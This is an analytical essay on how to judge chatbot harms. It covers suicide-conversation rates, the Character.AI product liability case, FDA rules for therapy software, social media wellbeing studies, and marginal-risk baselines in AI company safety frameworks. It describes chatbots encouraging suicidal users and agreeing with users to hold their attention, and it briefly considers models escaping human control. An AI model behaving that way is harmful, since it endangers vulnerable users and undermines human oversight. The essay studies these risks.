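For the overall trend, this may matter less than it seems. Suppose that 40 percent of the conversations in 2025 took place on other services and that those services didn't improve at all. The combined rate would then be about 0.44 instead of 0.33, which is still well below 0.60. To cancel the improvement completely, the other services would have had to give an inadequate reply every single time. (This takes the improvement at ChatGPT for granted.)

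But an overall trend can hide the opposite trend in a small group. Companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer personas for users to befriend or role-play with. In an invented example, these apps handle 5 percent of conversations, and their share of inadequate replies rises from 60 to 80 percent while the share for other chatbots falls from 60 to 33 percent. The overall share still falls, from 60 to about 35 percent, and the pattern counts as "mitigating".

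Companion apps may be different. Mengesha and colleagues note that these apps are popular with teenagers and designed to hold users' attention by agreeing with them. Most of the widely reported suicides that people have blamed on a chatbot involved teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues also cite a spring 2025 survey, which found that 52 percent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions and 12 percent used them for emotional support. The share of these users who talk about suicide could be far above 0.15 percent, or below it. We can't infer it from OpenAI's figure, which covers users of a different product and doesn't separate them by age.

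The Human Line Project's reports allow a very rough check of whether ChatGPT's rate applies to other chatbots. Of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 126 involved ChatGPT and 15 involved Character.AI. Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users in 2025 and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so Character.AI had roughly twice as many reports per user. Fifteen self-selected accounts are far too few to establish a difference in risk, and only 13 of the 185 people were under 18. Still, the reports don't support assuming that the rates are the same.

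Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses of teenagers and of companion apps. Both would require companies to publish figures like OpenAI's, broken down by age. As of May 2026, Google had not even released an overall figure for Gemini, the second most used service.

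## Should a chatbot be judged as a product, a medicine or social media?

Classifying a chatbot as a product, a medicine or social media brings in legal rules about proof as well as a base rate, and those rules determine who is worse off when figures are missing. If chatbots are products and Google publishes nothing about distress among Gemini users, a family suing the company has to build its case without those figures unless a court makes Google hand them over. A company with a new medicine has to produce the evidence itself before it can sell the drug. Social media companies can release a product without anyone's permission, so outside researchers have to look for harm afterwards, often with poor data.

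| Class | Who has to show what | When | Which harms count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The injured person shows that a defect caused the injury | After the harm | Injury to that person |
| Medicine | The maker shows that benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | Before sale | Side effects in the intended patients |
| Social media | Researchers and critics show that use lowers wellbeing | After years of use | Changes across a whole population |

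### Product liability and the Character.AI case

In an American product liability case, the injured person usually has to show that the product was defective and that the defect, more likely than not, caused the injury. Many courts call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided a foreseeable harm, so they often compare the product with a safer version of itself. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users, five of them die because of it, and a cheap age check would have saved four. One death per 10 million users is a low rate, but a jury could still find the chatbot defective. A product with a much higher death rate might not be defective if nobody could have made it safer.

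The best-known test of this approach for chatbots is Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with the app's characters. Character Technologies argued that the app was a service, so product liability law didn't apply. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of the case go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling is not evidence that the app caused the death.

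American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and earlier suits over video games and Dungeons & Dragons failed for that reason. But Garcia also complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no proper way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product for her claims about design defects like these, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the ruling extended to chatbots the reasoning that courts had already used in lawsuits against social media companies.

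The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected what the characters wrote. They compared the characters to video game characters and people on social media, since courts have protected expression in both. The judge replied that the important question was how a chatbot resembles them. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through things like plot and dialogue. The companies hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model were speech in that sense, so the court declined to treat them as speech at that stage. Byrnes made much the same point about comparing AI with biological risks.

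In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman suggested that early wins in such cases might give plaintiffs "false hope", though he also thought it possible that lawsuits would extinguish the AI industry. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The 2025 ruling is an early decision by one trial court, and other courts don't have to follow it.

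Courts will have more chances to decide how to classify chatbots. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a product liability case about a 13-year-old who used Gemini on a school-issued Chromebook.

Judging harm afterwards also makes compensation depend on whether the company can still pay. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported Character.AI's bankruptcy in October. People with claims against a bankrupt company generally have to share what is left with its other creditors.

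Product liability is also badly suited to small increases in risk spread over many people. If ChatGPT raised the rate of new psychotic disorders among its users by 5 percent, it would have caused only 5 of every 105 cases. Based on statistics alone, the chance that it caused a particular person's illness would be under 5 percent, and a court requires more than 50 percent. All of the 10,000 or more people it made ill each year could therefore lose their cases. A transcript can help a plaintiff because it shows what the chatbot wrote to them shortly before the harm. The cases that succeed are likely to be those with the most damning transcripts, whether or not they involve the most common kind of harm.

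### Approval before sale

American law treats software for mental illness as a medical device instead of a drug, but the burden of proof is similar. The maker has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the product is safe and effective, usually before selling it, except for the lowest-risk devices. According to FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Regulators can infer that intention from the product's design and distribution as well as from what the company says. Companies sell most mental health apps as wellness products, and the FDA hasn't reviewed them.

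The line between wellness and treatment depends largely on wording. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a company can say its product helps people manage stress or boosts their self-esteem, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. A company can even claim that an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". According to the guidance, qualifying as a wellness product doesn't show that a product is safe or works.

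This exemption covers only low-risk products. It excludes any product involving a technology that could endanger users without specific regulatory controls. The agency's examples of excluded products are physical hazards such as sunlamps, lasers and implants. A chatbot that encourages suicidal thoughts could arguably be excluded too, though that would stretch a test designed around burns and infections.

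Two people could have almost identical conversations about depression, one with a general chatbot that nobody has reviewed and the other with a product that needed a clinical trial. The agency usually expects such trials to assign participants at random. Many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo, so the control group typically gets a sham app that matches the real one except for the therapy.

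No generative AI product has yet met this standard for a mental health condition. Moen (2026) checked the agency's list in September 2026 for *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page on an app company's website, and found 1,614 authorisations for AI devices, none for such a product. The products the agency has authorised are much narrower. One recent example is a prescription program for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, which doesn't hold conversations.

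The approval routes involve a choice of comparator. The maker of a high-risk device must show that it is safe and effective in its own right. A device of low to moderate risk can qualify by being "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and new types of device have a separate route. The first chatbot therapist to be authorized could become the comparator for later ones, which might then need only to match its benefits, even if those were small.

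In November 2025 the FDA asked a committee of advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. The agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the advisers doubted a waiting list would make a good control group. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of an app's apparent benefit could come from hope or attention. For a version that would diagnose and treat people without a clinician, the advisers wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators. They also suggested testing whether the chatbot did as well as a device with human involvement. They were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. For children, they wanted large trials and a device designed for each age group.

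The committee's advice doesn't cover the chatbots most people use. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools.

The agency published a wider discussion paper in August 2026. In announcing it, FDA (2026) said that generative AI devices may bring risks that traditional software and earlier AI devices don't. Under the paper's approach, FDA would rate a function by how far it directs the user or acts on its own, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this approach leaves open which functions count as devices. It also notes that the maker of a finished device would have to evaluate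 it, even if another company built the underlying model. In Garcia's case, by contrast, the court let her pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA says on its page about the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Some lawyers doubt its authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Patients, clinicians and companies sent in hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports rating risk this way but asks the agency to leave out tools that don't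 meet the legal definition of a device.

Approval before sale is also becoming less strict. One question in the discussion paper is whether more uncertainty before release could be acceptable if companies monitored their devices closely afterwards. Under a pilot programme described in FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected companies can already offer devices for depression or anxiety before authorisation, as part of clinician-supervised care, while they collect data for an application. Devices with the potential for serious risk to patients aren't eligible. Calling a chatbot a medicine therefore no longer guarantees that its maker will have proved its benefits before anyone uses it.

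### Potatoes, glasses and social media

Evidence about social media comes mostly from surveys of people who already use it, and researchers have disagreed for years about what those surveys show. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed three large surveys covering 355,358 American and British teenagers. Researchers can define wellbeing and technology use in many ways and might choose definitions that give a striking result, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways and looked at the typical result. More technology use was associated with lower wellbeing, but it explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing between teenagers.

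To show how small this was, they compared it with other links in the same surveys.

| Compared with technology use | Size of the negative link with wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Being bullied | 4.3 times as large |
| Smoking marijuana | 2.7 times as large |
| Wearing glasses | 1.5 times as large |
| Regularly eating potatoes | 0.9 times as large |

Orben and Przybylski concluded that the effects were too small to justify a change in policy.

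The comparison with potatoes shows that a statistically significant link can be unimportant, since a survey this large can detect a link between wellbeing and almost anything. But the comparison doesn't show that technology is as harmless as potatoes. Presumably potatoes don't make teenagers unhappy, and the link exists because families who eat more of them differ in other ways. If technology did cause some unhappiness, the two correlations could be the same size even though only one reflected harm.

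In *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), the psychologists Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues objected that the analysis had combined social media with activities such as watching television, and girls with boys, which could hide a strong link in one group. They also thought that the percentage of variation explained was a poor guide to practical importance. Twenge and Keith Campbell had already used a different measure in *Media Use Is Linked to Lower Psychological Well-Being* (2019), comparing teenagers who spent at least five hours a day on digital media with those who spent less than one. The heavy users were 48 to 171 percent more likely to be unhappy, have low wellbeing or have risk factors for suicide.

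In 2022, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues used Orben and Przybylski's method to study social media use and mental health among girls. The typical results ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, meaning that girls whose use was one standard deviation higher had mental health scores about a tenth to a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Treated as simple correlations, those figures would explain roughly 1 to 6 percent of the variation in mental health, or 3 to 14 times Orben and Przybylski's maximum. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues also chose more alarming comparators, and found that social media use was more strongly linked to poor mental health than binge drinking, sexual assault, obesity or hard drug use were.

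Heavy use can explain a tiny share of the variation in depression among teenagers even when heavy users have a much higher risk of it. Suppose that 10 percent of teenagers are heavy users and that 10 percent of heavy users are depressed, compared with 5 percent of other teenagers. Heavy users are then twice as likely to be depressed, yet heavy use explains only about 0.4 percent of the variation in who is depressed. Among 100,000 teenagers, 500 more would be depressed than if heavy users had the same rate as the rest, and deciding whether that is a small number takes more than statistics.

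The comparison with hard drugs also has a weakness, because a correlation depends on how common a behavior is as well as how much it affects people. Imagine that 2 percent of girls use hard drugs and score one standard deviation lower on mental health, while 30 percent are heavy social media users and score 0.3 standard deviations lower. Both correlations are about 0.14, although the gap for drug users is more than three times as large. The comparison could help a government decide which problem accounts for more of the distress among girls, but a parent would be seriously mistaken to conclude from it that Instagram is worse for a daughter than hard drugs.

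Neither side's surveys can show whether phone use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappiness leads them to use their phones more. Twenge and Campbell also found the highest wellbeing among light users, not people who used no digital media, which doesn't fit the idea that every extra hour does harm. Orben and Przybylski stood by their conclusion in a published reply, but their later work supports looking at subgroups. With two colleagues, they found in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022) that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15.

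On the numbers alone, Twenge and Haidt argue more convincingly about averages, because an average over all teenagers and all technology is a poor guide to how social media affects 12-year-old girls. But a larger correlation in a subgroup still doesn't prove that social media causes harm, so Orben and Przybylski have the stronger argument about proof.

### The social media trials of 2026

American juries have reached verdicts without settling that dispute. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties.

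The Los Angeles jury had to decide what had happened to one person. Its verdict is compatible with Orben and Przybylski's 0.4 percent because a product can seriously harm some users while barely changing the average. The verdict also doesn't show how many other users have suffered in the same way.

These lawsuits began as test cases, which both sides use to judge what thousands of similar claims might be worth. But test cases are not a random sample, and some never reach a jury. A Florida teenager withdrew his suit against Meta five days before the trial was due to start, according to Law360's *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*. In September the two sides argued about whether jurors in the next trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. This dispute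 raises the problem of background rates, since a teenager from a violent home might have become depressed anyway.

The lawsuits have also moved social media closer to the class of products, because they treat a platform's design as the source of the harm. Anyone who now says chatbots should be treated "like social media" has to explain whether they mean the years of light regulation or the verdicts.

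### Testing the classes against chatbots

Chatbots are general-purpose, which is a bigger problem for the medical approach than for the other two. A trial tests a product for a stated use, in people with a stated condition. People talk to ChatGPT about homework, recipes, grief and their delusions, and OpenAI couldn't run a trial for each. The advisers' worry about a device drifting away from its intended use hardly applies to ChatGPT, which never had a single intended use. Product liability is easier to apply, because a court only has to consider the use that led to the injury.

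A chatbot's replies also differ from user to user, which makes it hard to apply the Florida court's distinction between design and ideas. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. But a court could reasonably call a chatbot's tendency to agree with people either a design defect, because the developer produced it through training, or an expression of ideas, because it reaches users only as words. The variation also complicates population studies, since two people who each spend an hour with the same chatbot may have completely different experiences. Studies of social media already face this problem because feeds are personal too.

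Frequent updates weaken evidence gathered before release. The FDA partly addresses this by letting a maker describe planned changes when it applies for approval and then make them without a new application. That works only if the maker controls the changes. Many chatbot therapists will run on another company's model, and the agency has asked how their makers could detect and respond to updates. Long population studies have a similar weakness, because the chatbot may no longer exist by the time researchers publish five years of data. In a lawsuit, a court can focus on the version that the injured person used.

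Finally, the people at risk from a chatbot may also be the people it helps. Medical regulators weigh benefits against side effects in the same patients. A population average can hide both the harm and the benefit. If 1 percent of users got worse by a full standard deviation, 20 percent improved by a twentieth of one, and the rest stayed the same, the average change would be zero. In court, benefits to other users do little to offset the injury to the person who was hurt, although a jury may consider what everyone else would have lost with a safer design.

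### Kaminski on the baggage of risk

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that describing the harms of AI as risks is a choice with consequences. She finds that American and European lawmakers have been converging on laws that try to manage harm in advance, through measures such as impact assessments and audits. This approach comes with what she calls "policy baggage" from the fields where it developed.

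Risk regulation tends to assume that people will adopt the technology and that the task is to fix its faults, when sometimes it might be better not to use it at all. It also tends to focus on harms that are easy to count. Kaminski also warns that it can disguise political decisions as technical ones, and that it usually does nothing to compensate people who have been hurt. The lighter version that lawmakers tend to use for AI lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide, since each injury can lead to a claim that puts pressure on the company to change.

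Her argument applies to much reasoning about reference classes, because comparing rates of harm leaves out harms nobody has measured. It is easier to estimate how many users have a psychotic episode than to say what a 13-year-old loses by confiding in a companion app instead of a friend. People can therefore mistake a low rate of countable harm for a low level of harm overall.

The criticism applies less to approval before sale, since a regulator that can refuse a product doesn't have to assume that people will use it. Kaminski also distinguishes several kinds of risk regulation, from the heavily quantitative methods that American agencies developed from the 1960s to the voluntary standards that companies use to manage their own risks. Lawsuits have drawbacks too, because somebody has to be hurt first and then have the money, time and evidence to sue.

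### Different classes for different harms

A single app, such as Character.AI, can cause harms that belong in different reference classes. Product liability fits Garcia's complaint that the app didn't check users' ages, because the alleged fault is specific, other designs were possible, and a court can ask whether one of them would have protected her son.

The app also offered characters labelled as psychologists and therapists, some described as experts in particular treatments. Garcia's lawyers treated this as deceptive marketing, and the court let that claim proceed. But a depressed user would also want to know whether talking to such a character helps, and a lawsuit about a single death can't show that. Finding out would require the kind of trial the FDA's advisers described, run before release and with a fair control group. It's less clear whether the agency could demand one, because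 its legal authority depends on what the company intended, and a company can say that its characters are fiction.

The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks suggests that ordinary use can make people slightly lonelier. Hardly anyone could win a lawsuit over that, and no regulator would have checked for it before approving a tool that people use mainly for work. Detecting it takes large studies of users, preferably with random assignment and separate results for groups such as teenage girls.

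Good results in one reference class don't excuse failures in another. For example, a trial showing that a therapist character relieves depression in adults would not justify letting a 13-year-old talk to it unchecked.

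## Is "no worse than what we already accept" a sound standard?

Judging whether people should tolerate a system's harms takes both an estimate of how often they occur and an acceptability standard, which is a level of risk that somebody has decided to tolerate. People often borrow this standard from a hazard they already live with, usually the car. *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (Wittasek, 2026) reports 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians. Americans could reduce that number by driving less or more slowly, but mostly they don't. According to the argument from cars, this shows that they accept about 39,000 deaths a year in return for a useful technology, so it would be inconsistent to reject an AI system that is just as useful and kills no more people.

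This standard is a good answer to anyone who demands that AI cause no harm at all. But if the benchmark is road deaths, it allows every new technology to kill as many people as road crashes do. A robotaxi replaces a human driver, so comparing it with, say, the average driver shows whether total deaths go up or down. A chatbot doesn't replace any drivers, so any deaths it causes add to the existing ones. If ten new technologies each killed 39,000 people a year, the same number as road crashes do, all ten would meet the standard, and together they would kill 390,000.

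People also accept cars only on certain conditions. Drivers need licences, and manufacturers have to fit seat belts and airbags. A carmaker couldn't leave out airbags today just because people in the 1960s drove without them. A chatbot company that skips a cheap safeguard on the ground that cars kill more people is holding itself to a looser standard than carmakers have to meet.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to ask first-year law students a related question. As Wittasek tells it, an evil god offers to make everyone's life more pleasant in exchange for the lives of a thousand young people, chosen at random each year. Nearly all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how this differed from cars, which he said in 1985 were killing about 55,000 Americans a year.

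The students were inconsistent to refuse the god's gift but accept cars only if the two cases have no relevant differences, and they may have several. Drivers have some control over their own risk, unlike the god's victims. Cars spread gradually and the deaths grew with them, so nobody agreed to 55,000 deaths in a single decision. Students who did find themselves inconsistent could also demand safer roads instead of taking the gift.

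### Voluntary risks, dread and control

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the argument from accepted hazards systematic in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that societies arrive by trial and error at a rough balance between risks and benefits, so accident statistics reveal what people will accept. He measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure, and benefit as what people spent on an activity or what it added to their incomes.

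Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about a thousand times higher from voluntary activities, such as driving and skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power stations. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit. He estimated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used that figure as a yardstick for nuclear power. He had a stake in the answer because he had worked on commercial nuclear power after the Manhattan Project, as *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes.

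Starr's factor of a thousand counts against the argument from cars. If driving is voluntary and an AI harm is not, then with equal benefits and exposure the equivalent toll would be about 39 deaths a year, not 39,000. How voluntary an AI harm is depends on who is harmed. Someone who confides in a chatbot has chosen to use it, at least in a loose sense, but a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack has made no such choice. Road deaths are not clearly voluntary either, since 18 percent of the Americans killed on the roads in 2024 were on foot.

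The factor is shaky because it rests on a few activities and on Starr's decisions about which ones were voluntary. The method also assumes that people knew the risks and could have refused them. In *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's results, Otway and Cohen (1975) noted that surveys are another way to find out what risks people will accept.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues ran such a survey for *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies. Participants judged the risks, the benefits and how much risk would be acceptable. They also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and how much they dread it.

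The answers didn't fit Starr's assumption that society had already found a balance. Participants saw little relation between the risks and benefits of the 30 items, and they generally thought the existing risks were too high. They allowed more risk for greater benefits only when they stated what level would be acceptable. The group was small and unrepresentative, but the result shows a weakness in the argument from cars, since people can live with a hazard for decades without thinking its present level is acceptable.

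Other characteristics mattered besides voluntariness. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reviewed this research, including a larger study in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Two factors explained most of the differences in the ratings. One was dread, which combined lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other was how unknown the risk was, which covered whether it was new, hard to observe, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

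Experts' judgements followed annual deaths much more closely than those of League members and students. Both of those groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first. When researchers repeated the 1978 survey with Americans almost forty years later, the order of the hazards had hardly changed, although dread had become more important.

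### Which of these differences are bias?

People treat equal death tolls differently, but that doesn't show that they should. A 1980 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called much American risk regulation irrational because Congress had ignored the cost of enforcing it. An article from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that Americans in the mid-1980s were 70 times as likely to die driving a route as flying it on a scheduled airline, despite widespread worry about air safety. Misplaced fear can lead to more deaths. If a government prevents 100 dreaded deaths with money that could have prevented 300 ordinary ones, 200 more people die.

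This objection is strong against dread as a mere feeling, but much weaker against concerns about consent and fairness. A skier enjoys skiing and can stop, but someone living beside a chemical plant may get none of the profit and be unable to move. Caring about that difference is a moral position, which can't be refuted by comparing death rates.

Unfamiliarity can justify extra caution, not because it makes a death worse, but because it makes the toll harder to estimate, and the possible errors don't cancel out. Suppose an analyst's best guess is that a new system will kill 39,000 people a year, but the true figure is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher. The average of 3,900 and 390,000 is about 197,000, five times the best guess. That justifies treating the system more cautiously than cars, whose toll is known from long records. The extra caution should shrink as the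 system builds up its own record. If it doesn't, bias is a more likely explanation than uncertainty.

How much weight to give the potential for catastrophe is also partly a matter of values. A death in a disaster is no worse for the person who dies than any other death, but a single event that kills a thousand people can also destroy the hospitals, families and workplaces that survivors depend on. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for the risk to one person and the risk of many deaths at once.

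### Which comparisons audiences accept

Companies have long tried to reassure people by comparing an industrial risk with driving or smoking. Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Slovic advised against this in a 1988 manual for managers of chemical plants. They ranked types of comparison by how readily they expected the public to accept them. The chatbot examples in this table are new.

| Rank | Type of comparison | Chatbot example |
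|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at different times, or against a standard | Share of inadequate replies this year and last year |
| 2 | Doing something against not doing it, or against an alternative | A person in crisis using a chatbot or a search engine |
| 3 | One source of a harm against all sources of it | Suicides involving chatbots and all suicides |
| 4 | Risk against cost or benefit, or against other causes of the same harm | Deaths caused and deaths prevented |
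| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks | Chatbot deaths and road deaths |

The ranking was advice based on experience and earlier criticism. Emilie Roth, Granger Morgan, Fischhoff and two colleagues tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990) by asking four different groups to rate the acceptability of 14 example statements from the manual. The groups' ratings did not correlate with the ranking.

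The participants were judging statements about a hypothetical plant, so they may have been more forgiving than angry neighbours at a public meeting would be. Even so, after this test nobody can cite the ranking as an established fact about audiences. An audience's approval also isn't evidence that a comparison is sound. The best objection to comparing chatbot deaths with road deaths is that it leaves out benefits, consent and the possibility of cheap safeguards, and that objection would apply even if everyone found the comparison persuasive.

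### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

AI companies apply a different version of "no worse than what we already accept". They often look at a new model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds, and rarely compare the model with cars. The absolute risk is the total, including the risk that existed without the model. If the yearly chance of some attack is 1 percent and a model raises it to 1.1 percent, the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points and the absolute risk is 1.1 percent.

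In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) think marginal risk is usually the better measure when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They add that marginal risk should be measured in absolute units, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Companies often assess marginal risk with an uplift study. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt a task either with the model or with something else, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. If the subject is dangerous, the volunteers work on a harmless substitute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to judge whether an increase is minimal or substantial against an appropriate base case. The result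 can depend almost entirely on which base case they choose. In an invented study, 26 percent of volunteers complete the task with the new model.

| Baseline | Completed the task with the baseline | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 5% | 21 points |
| Internet search | 10% | 16 points |
| Existing AI models | 24% | 2 points |

All three figures describe the same model. A company that reports only the last can truthfully say that its release makes little difference, while a critic can use the second to say that AI has made the task 2.6 times as easy to complete as it was with a search engine. Both would also have to explain how success at a stand-in task relates to real harm, which depends on how many people would attempt the harmful act and what else would stop them.

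*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, for example by assuming 2023 technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of company policies found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they were using.

### How small increases add up

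A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large increase. Suppose a company allows each new model to carry up to 10 percent more risk than the one before, and ten releases in a row use the full allowance. The total is then

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times the original risk, even though no single release has failed the test. After 20 releases it is 6.7 times. The steps also get bigger, since 10 percent of a larger number is more. The tenth release adds more than twice as much risk as the first did.

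Uplift studies could easily miss this kind of gradual increase. Imagine that 20 percent of volunteers complete a task with the original model and that each release raises the share by a tenth of its previous value, to 22 percent after the first release and 52 percent after the tenth. Researchers would need about 6,500 volunteers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the first rise at the usual significance level. A company that compared each release with the previous one in studies of ordinary size could find no significant increase ten times in a row. But if it compared the tenth release with the original model, about 32 volunteers in each group would be enough.

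A fixed baseline prevents this drift. If the company had capped risk at 50 percent above the original level, the fifth release would have exceeded the cap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses something like a fixed baseline for one danger, the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. Its threshold applies to models that could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. In a footnote's example, "otherwise" means in a world with only the best models of 2023.

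The same drift can happen across an industry even if no company releases more than one model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this the "boiling frog" problem. Each company compares its model with what rivals have already released and judges its own contribution to the risk small, and nobody is responsible for the total. They note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" from companies' use of marginal risk.

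### When a rival already offers the same thing

The best argument for a moving baseline is that refusing to release a model may prevent very little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model that only copies what is already cheap and easy to get adds minimal risk, though most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available. A fixed baseline treats the first model to create a danger the same as later models that only duplicate it.

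Whether the argument works depends on the harm. For a terrorist seeking technical help, Williams and colleagues say it works only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and would gain no extra advantage from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

The "no worse than what we already accept" argument mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it, unless it only takes users from the first. The argument is even weaker for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, releasing the second almost doubles the chance that at least one will.

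Marginal risk can also make every participant in a disaster look nearly blameless. *Marginal risk is BS*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11 percent a year. It is hard to see why other careless laboratories should excuse that risk. A discussion in the post's comments considers three developers who each independently pose an 80 percent risk. If the risk is of the same catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes it is 99.2 percent. If one developer stopped, the chance would still be 96 percent. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore only 3.2 percentage points, even though each poses an 80 percent risk on its own.

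The calculation is correct, and it shows that stopping alone would achieve little. It doesn't show that all three should carry on, since the chance would fall to zero if they all stopped. Some courts handle a similar problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places hold all five liable.

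Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies' baseline includes the models they expect competitors to release, each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### What company frameworks allow

Several leading companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks, leave room for comparisons with rivals. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from the October 2025 review by Williams and colleagues.

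| Company | Role of the comparison | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can help justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, with extra disclosure and approval | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Can lower required safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Can lower security if public models with weaker security are about as capable | September 2025 |
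| Meta | Counts a risk as critical only if the threat scenario would not occur without this particular model | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Measures what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Measures what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search | February 2025 |

If we read Meta's test literally, it has the strange consequence that when two companies offer equally dangerous models, neither model is critical, because the threat could still occur if either one were unavailable. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

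Anthropic has changed its position most openly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it did not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and colleagues note that the October 2024 version of the policy already allowed the company to lower its protections if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general commitment to keep the absolute risk of its own models at an acceptable level. It explains that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

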